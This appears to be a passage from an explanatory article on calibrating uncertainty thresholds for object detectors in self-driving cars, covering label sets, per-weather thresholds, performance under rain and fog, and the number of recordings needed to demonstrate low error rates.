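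Their last step returns a set of labels instead of a single one. For the person pushing a bicycle who scored 0.47 as a pedestrian and 0.47 as a cyclist, a set of all labels above 0.3 would contain both, and a car could brake for either. With DETR, sets averaging only 1.04 labels per box included the right label 95% of the time. But when Taylor and colleagues repeated some of the tests with YOLOv8x, one configuration returned about 41 of COCO's 80 labels per box, which would be almost useless to a car.

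### Separate thresholds for each kind of weather

A calibration set of images from sunny days doesn't resemble images taken in fog, so Taylor and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of weather. Using the DAWN photographs, they set a limit of 20% on the share of objects missed, counting an object as missed unless a predicted box matched it. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the images. With separate thresholds, the share missed was between 18.8% and 19.4% in every kind of weather, but there were 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

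That recovers real objects under domain shift, which none of the score corrections did. But it can also produce too many false detections to be practical, as it did in the night tests on BDD100K. The car must also know which threshold applies, and the researchers' programs for recognising the weather from the camera image couldn't reliably identify fog. Even within one kind of weather, the guarantee depends on new images resembling those used to set the threshold, so a threshold set in light mist carries no guarantee in dense fog.

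Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested what happens when an uncertainty threshold is used in conditions it wasn't chosen for. They combined four lidar networks, accepted a box only if at least three of them had found it, and rejected boxes whose uncertainty was above the threshold. They then measured the share of accepted boxes in each frame that were false. With a limit of 10%, a threshold that kept this share at 9% in clear weather let it rise to 17% in rain. The uncertainty measure separated right boxes from wrong ones just as well in rain, but there were more wrong boxes, and they were spread differently over the frames. With a limit of 1%, thresholds that still met it after a change in conditions rejected at least 71% of the correct boxes that three or more networks had found.

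Even these results depend on counting every frame as independent evidence. Consecutive frames show the same cars, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with each recording counted once. Only 5 of 240 comparisons then showed whether a threshold met its limit, and the other 235 were inconclusive.

A shortage of recordings limits how low an error rate engineers can demonstrate. To show that the rate is below α, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong, they need at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α) independent recordings, even if none contains an error. For a limit of 1%, that is 299 recordings. The same calculation applies to misses, and each kind of weather needs its own set of recordings. The part of nuScenes that Patel and Jung used has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight.
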